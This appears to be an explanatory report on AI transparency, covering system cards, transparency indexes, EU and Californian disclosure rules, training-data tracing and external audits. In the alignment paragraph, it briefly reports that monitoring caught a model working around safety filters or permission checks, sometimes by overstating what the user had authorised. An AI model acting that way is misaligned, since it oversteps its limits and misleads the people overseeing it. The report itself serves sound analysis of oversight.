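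These proposals suited programs with one task. A chatbot has thousands of uses, and the product includes filters and hidden instructions as well as a model. Developers therefore began to write system cards, which cover the model together with its safeguards. OpenAI's card for GPT-4, from March 2023, had about 60 pages, and cards have become much longer since. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, gathered 22 model and system cards totaling about 476,000 words. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, or roughly two hours of reading.

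Many other developers write much shorter cards, which follow no common pattern. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) analysed the documentation of five frontier models and 100 cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. These documents used 947 different section headings, 97 of them for information about how to use the model. More than 90% of the Hugging Face cards covered the model's architecture and test metrics, but only about 65% mentioned safety tests, often superficially.

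### A system card from September 2026

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 is more than 200 pages long. The two products share weights. Fable is available to anyone and has extra filters that block risky requests about biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser filters and is available only to vetted people and organisations. After a four-page summary and a short introduction, the card reports tests in seven areas.

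The summary is the most useful part for ordinary users. It reports that the model answers "I don't know" to factual questions less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and so gives more right answers and more wrong ones, which is a good reason to check its answers. It also states that the cybersecurity filters will block some harmless requests, which explains refusals that might otherwise look arbitrary. But few users will open such a long document before they ask the model a question.

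The introduction has one page on training. Anthropic describes the data as a "proprietary mix" of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. It also names its web crawler, which website owners can use to block it, and gives a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, which users can use to judge whether an answer may be out of date. The page names no sources, sizes or languages, so a buyer worried about copyright or a researcher studying bias learns almost nothing from it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the June models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, describes the data in nearly the same words, so a reader can't tell from the passage what changed. *Behold Mythos!*, a news report on the June release, notes that despite the card's length, Anthropic did not disclose the number of parameters (another word for weights), the architecture,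 or the training data and methods. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has only one sentence on the data, which mentions "diverse datasets" and the filtering of personal information.

Each section of the card states whether Anthropic tested Mythos, to see what the model can do, or Fable, to see what the public gets. Most firms can buy only Fable, so a result for Mythos may overstate both the help and the harm they can expect from Fable.

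About 45 pages then cover severe risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Anthropic judges that the model could help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a new one. Users and most buyers can do little with this information. Researchers can examine the argument and compare it with the findings of METR, an independent evaluator that tested the model's ability to speed up AI research. But they can't repeat the weapons tests without special access, and publishing every detail could be dangerous.

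The chapters on safeguards and on agents (models that act on a computer for the user) are the most useful for a buyer. They include results for prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a web page or file so the model obeys the attacker. Anthropic gives separate results for coding, computer use and browsing, so a firm that wants an agent to browse the web can look up the browsing results. A school or a health service can read the sections on child safety, self-harm and eating disorders.

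Nearly 50 pages cover alignment, or whether the model acts as its developer and users intend. Monitoring inside Anthropic caught the model working around safety filters or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. Researchers can use these findings to decide what to test for, but only Anthropic has the logs behind the figure. The rate is also hard to interpret without the total number of monitored outputs, since 0.01% of ten million would be a thousand cases.

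The next chapter covers the model's welfare, and the appendix prints the interview questions, which researchers could put to other models. The last chapter has 40 pages of capability tests, including legal, office and healthcare tasks. A buyer can use it to draw up a shortlist, but should not assume that its comparisons with competitors are like for like. Anthropic took most competitors' figures from those companies' own publications or from public leaderboards, and Campsie and colleagues point out that companies often run the same benchmark in different versions, or with different tools or settings. OpenAI warns readers not to compare most scores in its own earlier cards with those in its new ones.

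Cards also change after publication. OpenAI revised GPT-6 Astra's scores on a health benchmark nineteen days after release because it had misconfigured the test. In June, Anthropic took sixteen days to correct a card's summary, which rated the alignment risk as "low" when the detailed section rated it as "very low". In September it raised the rating from "very low" to "low". Anyone comparing summaries with only the first version of the June card could have missed the increase, because that version already said "low". Both companies list their corrections at the front of the card, which is good practice, but a buyer who relies on a card should keep a dated copy.

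### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

Since 2023, researchers from Stanford and other universities have scored companies on what they disclose about their foundation models, which are general models that others can build on, including the large language models behind chatbots. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) uses 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. Of these, 34 concern what goes into a model, such as data, labour, computing power and energy. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its design, tests and release, and 36 concern its use, including who uses it and how the company enforces its rules. For instance, a company earns the point for licensed data by naming its five largest sources.

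The team asked 23 companies for a report on their flagship model as of May 2025, and seven sent one. The team searched public documents for information on six others, with help from an AI agent. On average, the agent found material that people had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed material that people had found on 8. Two researchers then scored every indicator separately and agreed in 89.4% of cases. The companies had a week to respond to their draft scores, and many argued their case in long exchanges. This stage added almost 10 points to the average score and 19 points to the score of AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer.

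A score therefore depends partly on how much effort the company puts in. The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54 points, and the other six averaged 25. Writing a report lets a company disclose information it had never published and the team could not have found. But secretive companies may also be less willing to write one. On six indicators that depend on public material, such as open weights and terms of use, the companies with their own reports still scored higher, with 4.6 points compared with 3.5.

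| Company | Score in 2025 | Change since 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 72 | +16 |
| AI21 Labs | 66 | down by less than 10 |
| Anthropic | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 41 | −6 |
| Amazon | 39 | −2 |
| OpenAI | 35 | −14 |
| DeepSeek | 32 | new |
| Meta | 31 | −29 |
| Alibaba | 26 | new |
| Mistral | 18 | −37 |
| Midjourney | 14 | new |
| xAI | 14 | new |

The mean score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM received the highest score in the index's history. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all published model weights but still finished in the lower half. Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, where they earned an average of 15% of the available points.

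### The fall from 58 to 41

Stanford announced the results under the headline *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025). The 17-point drop overstates that decline because the index did not score the same companies in both years. Only nine companies appear in both editions, and their average fell by 5 or 6 points, from about 55 to 49. The addition of four companies, which averaged 21.5, accounts for about half of the 17-point drop. The rest comes from the lower scores of the nine returning companies and the departure of five others that had averaged about 63 in 2024.

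The scale also changed. Wan and colleagues kept only 9 indicators unchanged, revised 36 and added 55. They made several stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point by describing its model's capabilities as broadly as "text generation", but now it has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. Other changes made points easier to earn. Companies need to name only their five largest data sources, not all of them, and they can earn some points by stating that they lack a figure and naming the supplier that has it. The totals don't show how far these changes offset each other. IBM and Writer raised their scores on the new scale, so it does not rule out high scores.

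Mistral's 37-point drop had several causes. The company wrote its own report in 2024, on a model with open weights, while the Stanford team wrote the 2025 report, on a closed model and using the new indicators.

Better evidence of a decline comes from companies that stopped disclosing facts they used to disclose. AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data (1.2 trillion tokens), its computing power and its energy use in 2024, but none of these in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming Microsoft Azure as its computing provider. Meta had reported using 16,000 processors of a particular type, but for Llama 4 it gave only the type and the total hours. It also published no technical report for Llama 4 and no list of restricted behaviours, which it had given for Llama 2. In its card for GPT-4, OpenAI explained how it detects misuse and warns or bans users, but it included much less on this in the card for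 o3, its 2025 flagship. These comparisons involve different models, but in each case the company told buyers less about the newer one.

Companies also became less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said it did not see itself as an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. Changes to the indicators cannot explain this drop. Overall, the evidence points to a real decline in transparency at several leading companies, but a much smaller one than the two averages suggest.

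The earlier rise in the average, from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, needs a similar correction, because 2024 was the first year the team asked companies for their own reports. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) used the same 100 indicators as the first edition, but the new reports made information public on an average of 16.6 indicators per company. It is unknown whether the trend has continued, because no 2026 edition had appeared by early December 2026 and the models in the latest edition, such as Claude 4 and Grok 3, are several generations old.

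### What a point does not show

The scorers check a company's text against the indicator's definition, but for most indicators they cannot check whether the text is true. IBM reported that its Granite 3 8B model cost 10 million dollars, including 4 million for data processing, and Writer reported that its models cost 7 to 8 million. Both companies earned the point, although nobody outside them can confirm the figures.

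Even an accurate figure may be of little use. Wan and colleagues quote risk results from IBM's report that are for Granite 3.0, but the model in the index is Granite 3.3. A buyer of the newer version would want to know whether the results still hold. Meta reported that training Llama 4 caused 1,999 tons of greenhouse gas emissions when measured by location, and none when measured by market, because the company matches its electricity use with purchases of renewable energy. Both accounting methods are accepted, but only the location-based figure gives an idea of the power plants' actual emissions.

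Another limit is that every point carries equal weight. Every company earned the points for terms of use and a change log, and each counts as much as a reproducible test of the model's risks. A company could gain ten points by publishing documents that are easy to produce and still withhold what a particular buyer most needs to know.

### Test results that outsiders cannot repeat

Every one of the 13 companies except Midjourney, an image company, published tests of its model's capabilities. Only AI21 Labs and IBM released the code and prompts that would let others repeat the tests. These details matter because a score can change with the wording of the prompt, the number of attempts and the tools the model may use. Only four companies, AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI, published results of risk tests when they released the model, and outsiders could reproduce only IBM's. Anthropic, IBM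 and OpenAI also reported how well their safeguards worked, but none of the 13 gave enough detail for anyone to repeat those tests.

No company adequately disclosed the overlap between its training data and its test questions. Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions and 50 of them, with their answers, were in the training data. The model answers all 50 from memory and gets 60% of the other 150 right, which is 90 questions. Its published score is then:

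(50 + 90) ÷ 200 = 70%

The same model scores 60% on questions it has not seen. A buyer whose own documents are new to the model should expect the lower figure. When training data is closed, only the developer can directly search it for overlaps with test questions. Anthropic's September card lists the sources blocked for Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult benchmark. Blocking a website keeps the model from looking up answers during the test, but the model may still have learned them in training.

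Wan and colleagues offer a commercial explanation for the pattern. Good capability scores help sell a model, while published risks may expose the company to lawsuits. Developers also have a legitimate reason to keep some prompts private, since published prompts can end up in the training data of later models and spoil the test. But a company can publish the overlap figure without revealing any prompts.

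### A rival ranking

*AI Transparency Atlas* ranks companies very differently from the Stanford index. Mamirov and colleagues built software that searches the web for a model's documentation and has three language models rate each item as detailed, mentioned or absent. The software uses the majority rating. Rating 50 models cost less than three dollars. xAI, which tied for last in the Stanford index, scored about 80%, near the top with Microsoft and Anthropic. Most providers scored below 60%.

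This is partly because the Atlas gives 45% of its weight to safety tests and critical risks and only 15% to data, whereas a third of Stanford's points concern data and other inputs. The Atlas also reviewed newer documentation, including that of Grok 4.1, while Stanford scored Grok 3. But the Atlas's method may reward a company for merely mentioning the right topics. Campsie and colleagues describe Grok 4.6, a later model, as the first Grok with any extensive model card, which fits poorly with a high mark for xAI's earlier documents. Until someone compares the software's ratings with those of human experts, the Atlas is more useful for finding gaps than for ranking companies. The largest gaps it found were in tests for deception, invented facts and child safety.

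### What EU law requires

The indexes measure disclosure that is mostly voluntary. In the EU, however, Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document them, and two annexes specify the minimum content for different readers.

| Information | Regulators | Firms that build on the model | The public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks, rules of use, release date, licence | On request | Yes | No duty |
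| Architecture and number of parameters | On request | Yes | No duty |
| Input and output formats, means of integration | On request | Yes | No duty |
| Type and origin of the data, methods of curation | On request | Yes | Separate summary |
| Design choices and training methods | On request | No | No duty |
| Computing power and energy used | On request | No | No duty |
| Test results | On request | Enough to understand capabilities and limits | No duty |

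The regulators are the European Commission's AI Office and the national authorities. The code of practice, which independent experts wrote to help developers comply, includes a form that collects all these items and marks who may receive each one. Developers keep the form up to date in their own files, and regulators see it only if they ask. The public gets a separate summary of the training data, such as Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5. The code only encourages developers to consider publishing the rest.

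Under these rules, a European firm that integrates a closed model into its own system would have a right to know the model's architecture and number of parameters, details that Stanford found many developers don't publish. A town hall that subscribes to a finished chatbot is a deployer, and Article 53 doesn't entitle it to the same information. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from both sets of documentation unless the model poses what the Act calls a systemic risk.

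Seven of the 13 companies in the index signed the whole code: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Mistral, OpenAI and Writer. xAI signed only part of it, and the other five did not sign. Companies that do not sign must still meet the duty in some other way. Signatories, including xAI, scored 11.2 points higher on average than non-signatories, but the code is unlikely to be the cause, because it appeared when the 2025 scoring was already under way. Wan and colleagues expected little effect before August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to impose penalties. They acknowledge that Rishi Bommasani, one of the leaders of the index, also helped write the code.

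Regulators can check more than anyone else because they can demand the documentation and penalise a developer that withholds it. But the public can't see the completed documentation, so outsiders can't judge its quality or tell how often regulators ask for it.

### Documentation as a criterion for buyers

A buyer can insist on documentation where the law doesn't require it. In *MÖVE*, Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) present a benchmark from the Bundesdruckerei, the federal printing company, for German public authorities. In their experience, authorities often choose a model because of media coverage or because they prefer a German supplier. The benchmark covers 39 models and ten German-language datasets. It tests how well a model summarises texts, answers questions and extracts topics, and also rates invented content, energy use, political values and the provider's transparency. It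 rates transparency with a matrix of set questions about each provider. No model came first on every criterion.

This means that authorities consider documentation alongside performance when they compare products. Fung, Graham and Weil found that disclosure works when it informs decisions people already make, and authorities already make procurement decisions. To influence developers, authorities would have to give transparency substantial weight and accept a somewhat weaker model from a better-documented provider. Dalerci and colleagues expect interest to grow because Article 53 makes documented compliance more relevant to public bodies.

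The Stanford scores somewhat support the idea that buyers influence how much companies disclose. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, against 30 for the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. A business that builds a product on a model takes on some of its risks, so it has reason to ask about data and tests. Four companies are a small sample, though, and one of them, Amazon, scored only 39.

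### Late cards, missing cards and the reasons for them

A model card can inform a buyer's decision only if it is published before the decision is made. OpenAI published the card for GPT-6 Astra on the day it released the model, but developers have not always done so. In 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public about three weeks before publishing its card, saying that the release was experimental. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 that spring without a system card, arguing that it was not a frontier model. In 2026 OpenAI's card for GPT-5.4 covered the Thinking version but not the Pro version.

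Calling a model "experimental" is a poor excuse for not documenting it once anyone can use it, because its errors affect people in the same way as any other model's. OpenAI's argument is better for catastrophic risks, since a model weaker than its predecessors is unlikely to add new ones. But a firm that uses the model on its help desk still needs to know how often it invents facts. California law now limits developers' discretion by requiring a report when they release a new frontier model.

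Developers also give reasons for leaving information out of the model cards they publish. In the 2025 index, Anthropic said it withheld information on 27 indicators because it was proprietary. Amazon acknowledged not disclosing information on 33 indicators, and Google on 30. Google gave the most specific reasons. It argued that details of training data could help attackers poison the data, that the industry has no standard method for reporting environmental effects, and that figures for computing power, combined with the architecture and number of parameters, could help rivals reconstruct its approach.

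The last argument is plausible for a frontier company. IBM and Writer publish their computing figures, but they have fewer secrets that a leading rival would want. Security is a weaker reason for disclosing nothing. Wan and colleagues note that Anthropic and Google, which both cite security elsewhere, disclose how they protect their weights against theft in enough detail to earn the point.

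## Disclosure of training data

Training data ranges from web pages to sample answers written by hired experts. The Stanford index found that companies disclose less about this data than about almost anything else. The EU and California now require developers to publish a summary of it.

### What outsiders can learn from the data

Training data can answer some questions about a model. A ministry in Malta would want to know how much Maltese text a model was trained on, because a model trained on little will probably write the language badly. A novelist may want to know whether the developer copied her book, and a patient may want to know whether the developer used his forum posts about an illness. A buyer can look for gaps, such as a change in tax law that came after the data was collected.

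These people need different amounts of detail. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes describing the data from giving access to it. Access can mean finding out whether a single document is in the data, seeing a sample, or seeing the whole dataset. A good description is enough for the ministry and the buyer, but the novelist needs to know whether a particular document is in the data. She can't reliably find out by questioning the model, because a model can memorise a text without reproducing it.

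Even disclosing the whole dataset would not explain a particular answer, because a model's behaviour depends on the combined effect of all its training and on the prompt. Someone who had read every document would still not know why a chatbot advised one customer against a loan. A lopsided dataset is a good reason to test a model for bias, but it does not show how biased the model is, since later training may have reduced the bias or made it worse.

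### The European template

Under Article 53 of the AI Act, developers must publish a summary of their training data on a set form. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form and its rules. Free and open-source models are exempt from the Act's other documentation duties, but not from this one. Developers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

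| Field | What the developer must publish | What it may keep back |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Provider, model versions, EU release date, any earlier model it modified | Nothing |
| Size and content | One of three size bands each for text, images, audio and video, and the kinds of content | Exact sizes and the mix of sources |
| Dates and languages | Latest collection date, languages covered | Each language's share |
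| Public datasets | Name and link for each large one, a general description of the rest | Names of smaller ones |
| Licensed data | Whether there is any, and in which media | Licensors and works |
| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a general description | Names not publicly known |
| Crawled websites | Crawler names, purpose and behaviour, dates, kinds of site, top 10% of domain names | Other domains, individual pages |
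| User data | Whether the developer used chats or data from its other services, and which services | Amounts |
| Synthetic data (made by AI) | Names of the models that made it, or a description if they are not on the market | Amounts |
| Other sources | A description, for example of digitised books | Details |
| Copyright opt-outs | Measures taken to respect them | Nothing specified |
| Illegal content | A general description of the filters | Internal practices |

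The size bands provide very little information. For text, the middle band runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, and the top band has no upper limit. Maynard compared eleven summaries and found Grok 4.5 in the same top band as an open model with only three billion parameters.

A public dataset counts as large if it exceeds 3% of all the public data used in the same medium. A developer that trains on 10 trillion tokens of public text must therefore name any public text dataset above 300 billion tokens. It could cover ten datasets of 250 billion tokens each with a general description, even though together they would make up a quarter of the public text.

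The domain list is the most useful field for copyright holders. A developer that used content from two million domains must list the 10% that supplied the most, or 200,000 domains. Smaller companies list 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. A large newspaper would appear on such a list, but a novelist's own website probably would not. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell rightsholders on request whether they used content from an unlisted domain.

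The Commission varied the level of detail by source to protect trade secrets. It requires little detail about licensed data because the rightsholders are parties to the contracts. That reasoning is fair for publishers, but their authors may know nothing of the deal, and a researcher studying bias learns only that some licensed text exists. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticizes the Commission for weakening the level of detail and replacing exact figures for size and composition with broad ranges. The exact mix of sources is plausibly worth keeping secret because it reflects costly experiments, but a rival would probably gain little from a total rounded to the nearest trillion tokens.

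The AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026. It can check whether a developer has filled in the form correctly and can fine the developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. It won't check whether a developer used a particular work, so the novelist would have to pursue that herself, in court if necessary.

### A detailed summary and a thin one

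The Swiss National AI Institute's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers version 1.5 of Apertus, a family of open models released in July 2026. It gives the amount of text as 17 trillion tokens, although ticking the top size band would have been enough. It also names 18 large datasets, with a link and a licence for nearly every one, and points to a complete list of the smaller ones.

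OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) names one public dataset, Common Crawl, an archive of web pages. It doesn't say which version, and the archive grows with every crawl, so website owners can't look up whether the text OpenAI used includes their pages. OpenAI lists types of site, such as "region-specific portals", instead of the top domain names. It answers "no" when asked whether the training data includes users' interactions with the model, and "yes" when asked about interactions with its other products, naming ChatGPT and Codex as examples. The distinction may be correct, since GPT-6 Astra was not yet on sale, but a ChatGPT user who read only the first answer would wrongly conclude that OpenAI used no ChatGPT data.

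The Swiss summary discloses less than OpenAI does in some fields. It confirms the use of crawlers and synthetic data but gives no details of either, whereas OpenAI names its crawler and three of the models that generated its synthetic data.

Detail also lets readers find mistakes. The Swiss developers state that they excluded data under share-alike licences, which require anyone who adapts the material to publish the result on the same terms. But they list one speech dataset under both a share-alike and a more permissive licence, without stating which part they used. A reader can follow the link and ask about this. Little in OpenAI's summary is specific enough to check in this way.

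Researchers at Trinity College Dublin grade the summaries from A+ to F. The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* gives Apertus 1.5 a B+ for transparency and an A+ for usefulness, and GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains the method, which scores up to 242 weighted items. Items that don't apply are left out, which favours developers with little to declare. Bria AI, which reported training only on licensed data, scored 100% for transparency in every section on data sources, even though the form requires almost nothing about such data.

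In January 2026 Blankvoort and colleagues found only four documents labelled as public summaries, and none from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, four days before enforcement began. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported on 7 August that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled. The lab has since found 80 summaries and counts 46 as missing. The prospect of fines seems to have persuaded companies to publish summaries, but not to name those websites, which is the information copyright holders need most. The lab also cites a report by the news site Euractiv that the AI Office is investigating compliance.

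### California's AB 2013

AB 2013 has applied since 1 January 2026 to anyone who makes a generative AI system available to Californians, or substantially modifies one, including systems released as far back as 2022. It exempts some security, aviation and defence systems. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets on its own website. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, goes through the twelve topics. They include:

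- the sources or owners of the datasets, and how the data serve the system's purpose
- the number and types of data points, for which ranges and estimates are allowed
- whether the data include copyrighted, trademarked or patented material, and whether the developer bought or licensed them
- whether they include personal information or aggregate consumer information
- how the developer cleaned them, when it collected and first used them, and whether it used synthetic data

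The law addresses copyright more directly than the European form does, but it has no form, thresholds or list of domains, and it sets no penalty. The state would probably have to sue under its Unfair Competition Law to enforce it.

Readers can at least compare the summaries a company publishes under Californian and European law. According to Popular AI, OpenAI's Californian summary dates the start of its data collection to around 2018. Its European summary for GPT-6 Astra gives a crawling period that began around March 2013, more than two years before OpenAI was founded. Perhaps the earlier pages came from someone else's archive, but neither document explains the difference.

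### xAI's challenge

Elon Musk's company xAI sued California's attorney general on 29 December 2025 over the state's training data law. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's claim that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public". xAI argues that forcing it to reveal them takes its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. It adds that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. California replies that the law requires only high-level descriptions and that xAI has not identified a specific secret it would have to publish.

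Judging by current practice, the state has the stronger argument. xAI's California summary names broad groups such as public internet data, which any competitor could have guessed, and the company has also published a European summary for Grok 4.5. But requiring less detail, which weakens the objection about secrecy, also makes a summary less useful to a novelist or a researcher.

xAI also objects to compelled speech. The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them. xAI wants the courts to apply strict scrutiny, under which California would have to show a compelling interest and a law closely fitted to it. California argues that the summaries are factual statements about a product, which face an easier test, and that they help people compare systems and judge where biases might come from. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026)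 sets out its support for a relaxed standard where a law promotes accurate information about commercial products.

The company's complaint that the law is too vague may be the hardest for the state to answer. The twelve topics are open-ended, and "high-level" could mean a paragraph or a long inventory. At the appeal hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. A form like the Commission's would have removed much of the vagueness.

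District Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law on 4 March 2026. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, applied intermediate scrutiny and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals heard the appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision by 28 November. Developers must comply in the meantime. The appeal concerns only temporary relief for xAI, so the constitutional claims will remain open whatever the court decides. However, Lawfare expects the level of scrutiny the court chooses to affect other AI transparency laws.

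### Open weights and open data

A developer can also publish the data itself. Most models described as open, including those from DeepSeek and Meta, come with open weights but without their training data. Anyone can download such a model, test it for bias, examine its internal activity and keep a fixed version for later comparison, but they can't search the text it was trained on.

EPFL's *Apertus* describes a model trained only on publicly available data, and the Swiss team also releases its training code and intermediate versions of the weights. Outsiders can search the datasets for a book, measure the share of text in Maltese, or look for test questions with their answers. They can also check whether the team kept its promises about opt-outs. The team removed pages from websites that had blocked common AI crawlers by January 2025, including pages collected in earlier years. Pages from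 sites that opted out later may still be in the data, and the sites' owners can check.

Some checks require both a model's weights and its training data. The Swiss developers skipped roughly every fiftieth token when training the model to predict text, so that it would not memorize long passages. A researcher can test whether this worked by giving the model the start of a training document and comparing its continuation with the original.

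Publishing training data can spread personal information further, and contracts may forbid it, as IBM's did for Project Debater's newspaper articles. Publication also doesn't prove what a model was trained on. Shen and colleagues distinguish between whether the model was trained on the published data and whether the developer left anything out. Researchers can get some evidence on the first by checking whether the model assigns a higher probability to the published text than to similar text outside its training data. Omissions are much harder to detect unless someone already suspects a particular source. Cryptographers are working on proofs that would not require publishing the data.

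### Tracing an answer with OLMoTrace

When a model's training data is open, people can search it for the words of the model's answers. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, does this for the institute's open OLMo models. For the 32-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, it searches 4.6 trillion tokens in about 3.2 billion documents, which takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer of roughly 450 tokens.

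The search is fast because it uses an index prepared in advance. The index lists every position in the training text in alphabetical order of the words that follow, so the software can look up a phrase much as a person looks up a name in a phone book. It can find the right place in a list of 4.6 trillion entries by halving the list about 42 times.

After the model answers, OLMoTrace looks for the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training data. It ignores stretches that begin or end inside a word or run across sentences. Most of the remaining stretches are commonplace, so the software multiplies the frequencies of the tokens in each one and keeps those with the lowest products, which are the long and unusual ones. It keeps one stretch for every twenty tokens of the answer, or about 23 for an answer of average length. It then retrieves up to ten documents for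 each stretch, merges overlapping stretches, and ranks the documents by how many distinctive words they share with the question and answer. The user sees highlighted phrases and can click on one to read the documents.

If a model writes that "gambling is a public health issue with potential for harm", OLMoTrace might find that phrase in a news article in the model's training data. But the model might have written the same sentence without that article, because it had learned the idea from hundreds of other texts. Its most important source might have been a paraphrase or a report in another language, which an exact search can't find. The model could also attribute a phrase from its training data to a study that doesn't exist. OLMoTrace's developers warn users not to treat the documents it finds as causes of the answer or as evidence for it.

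The novelist wants to know whether the developer copied her book, and answering that doesn't require proof of cause. A company with a closed model could run this kind of search on its own data and tell her yes or no without publishing the dataset. Neither the European template nor AB 2013 requires companies to do this.

### Estimating influence

To find a cause, a researcher would have to ask how the answer would have changed if a given document had been left out of training. The direct test is to train the model again without it, which is far too expensive to repeat for billions of documents. Influence methods estimate the result from the finished model. In the version that Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang introduced to modern machine learning in 2017, the influence of document d on answer a is roughly:

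influence ≈ g(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(d)

Here g(a) lists how a small change in each weight would affect the probability of the answer, and g(d) does the same for the document. If the two lists largely agree, training on the document made the answer more probable. The matrix H corrects for interactions between the weights. It has an entry for every pair of weights, or 64 billion billion entries for a model with 8 billion weights, so researchers have to approximate it.

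Calculating g(d) for every document takes roughly as much computation as one pass of training and requires the weights as well as the data. In 2023 Roger Grosse and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to models with up to 52 billion parameters, but searched only a fraction of the training text. The most influential passages for their smallest models often just shared words with the answer, while those for the largest were more often related by theme, and a tool such as OLMoTrace would miss these thematic matches.

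In 2024, Tyler Chang and colleagues at Google compared word search with their influence method, using an 8-billion-parameter model and more than 160 billion tokens of text. Word search was better at finding passages that stated a fact, while the influence method was better at finding passages that made the model more likely to produce the fact after a little further training on them. The document that best supports an answer is therefore often not the one that most influenced the model to give it. Influence estimates are also uncertain. Juhan Bae and colleagues showed in 2022 that, for neural networks, influence functions often disagree with the results of removing the data and retraining.

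## Audits by outsiders

Developers write their own model cards and data summaries, and outsiders can check only parts of them. In an audit, someone else runs the examination. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) defines an audit as a systematic and independent process of gathering evidence about an organisation or its product, evaluating it and reporting the result to the people concerned. Much of what companies call an audit does not meet this definition, for instance because the company picked the tests or kept the result to itself.

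### Auditing the company, the model and the application

Mökander and colleagues propose three separate audits. A governance audit examines the developer, and might cover who can stop a release and what happens when an employee reports a danger. A model audit tests the trained model before release. An application audit tests a finished product in its setting, such as a bank's help desk.

The division makes sense because one firm trains a language model and thousands of others use it. Someone auditing the model may discover that it invents figures when it summarises long contracts, but can't know whether any bank will use it for that. The bank's auditor can test the help desk with real mortgage questions, but can't find out whether the developer ignored a warning. Under the proposal, each auditor passes findings on to the next, so the bank's auditor would know to start with long contracts.

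The proposal deliberately leaves open who should carry out the audits and how to make sure anyone acts on them. Both questions have proved harder to settle than what to examine.

### One audit from start to finish

Anthropic argued in its February 2026 Risk Report that Claude Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research and development. The evaluator METR (2026) reviewed that argument. The audit was small, covering only one section of the report, but METR documented every stage.

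In METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the reviewers assessed whether Anthropic had supplied enough information to support the report's major claims, whether its analysis was rigorous, and what the company could do to reduce the risk. These criteria apply to an argument and don't set a pass mark for the model.

METR received unpublished material from Anthropic and drew on what it had learned in an earlier review. The report relied heavily on evidence the public could not see, including a survey of staff who used the model, internal tests of its research ability, and monitoring for signs that research was speeding up. METR did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave this evidence out of the report.

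The testing consisted largely of comparing Anthropic's conclusions with the evidence for them. METR criticised the staff survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from such surveys. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". A more basic objection was that Anthropic's reasoning considered only the full automation of research, although a model could speed up AI research a great deal before it could do all of it, and that might also be dangerous.

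METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone, but by then its own evaluations had indicated that the model could not do research unaided in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported a case where it did. So Anthropic had reached the right conclusion on inadequate grounds. This matters mainly for later models, because a company whose weak argument is accepted for a weak model may use it again for a stronger one.

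METR published two versions of the review on 8 May 2026. One covers the report as METR first received it, and the other anticipates Anthropic's corrections. METR recommended that readers use the first, and promised another review if changes in the revised report affected its opinion. It also advised Anthropic to survey more people, offer finer answer options and report evidence that would give earlier warning. METR could not enforce this advice, and by then customers had been using the model for about three months.

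### What an auditor can learn from each kind of access

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it makes possible | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs | Test questions, attempts to provoke bad answers | Causes of failures, the separate effect of filters |
| White-box | Weights, internal activity, the ability to train the model further | Systematic search for inputs that break the model, study of its computations | Training data, reasons for the developer's decisions |
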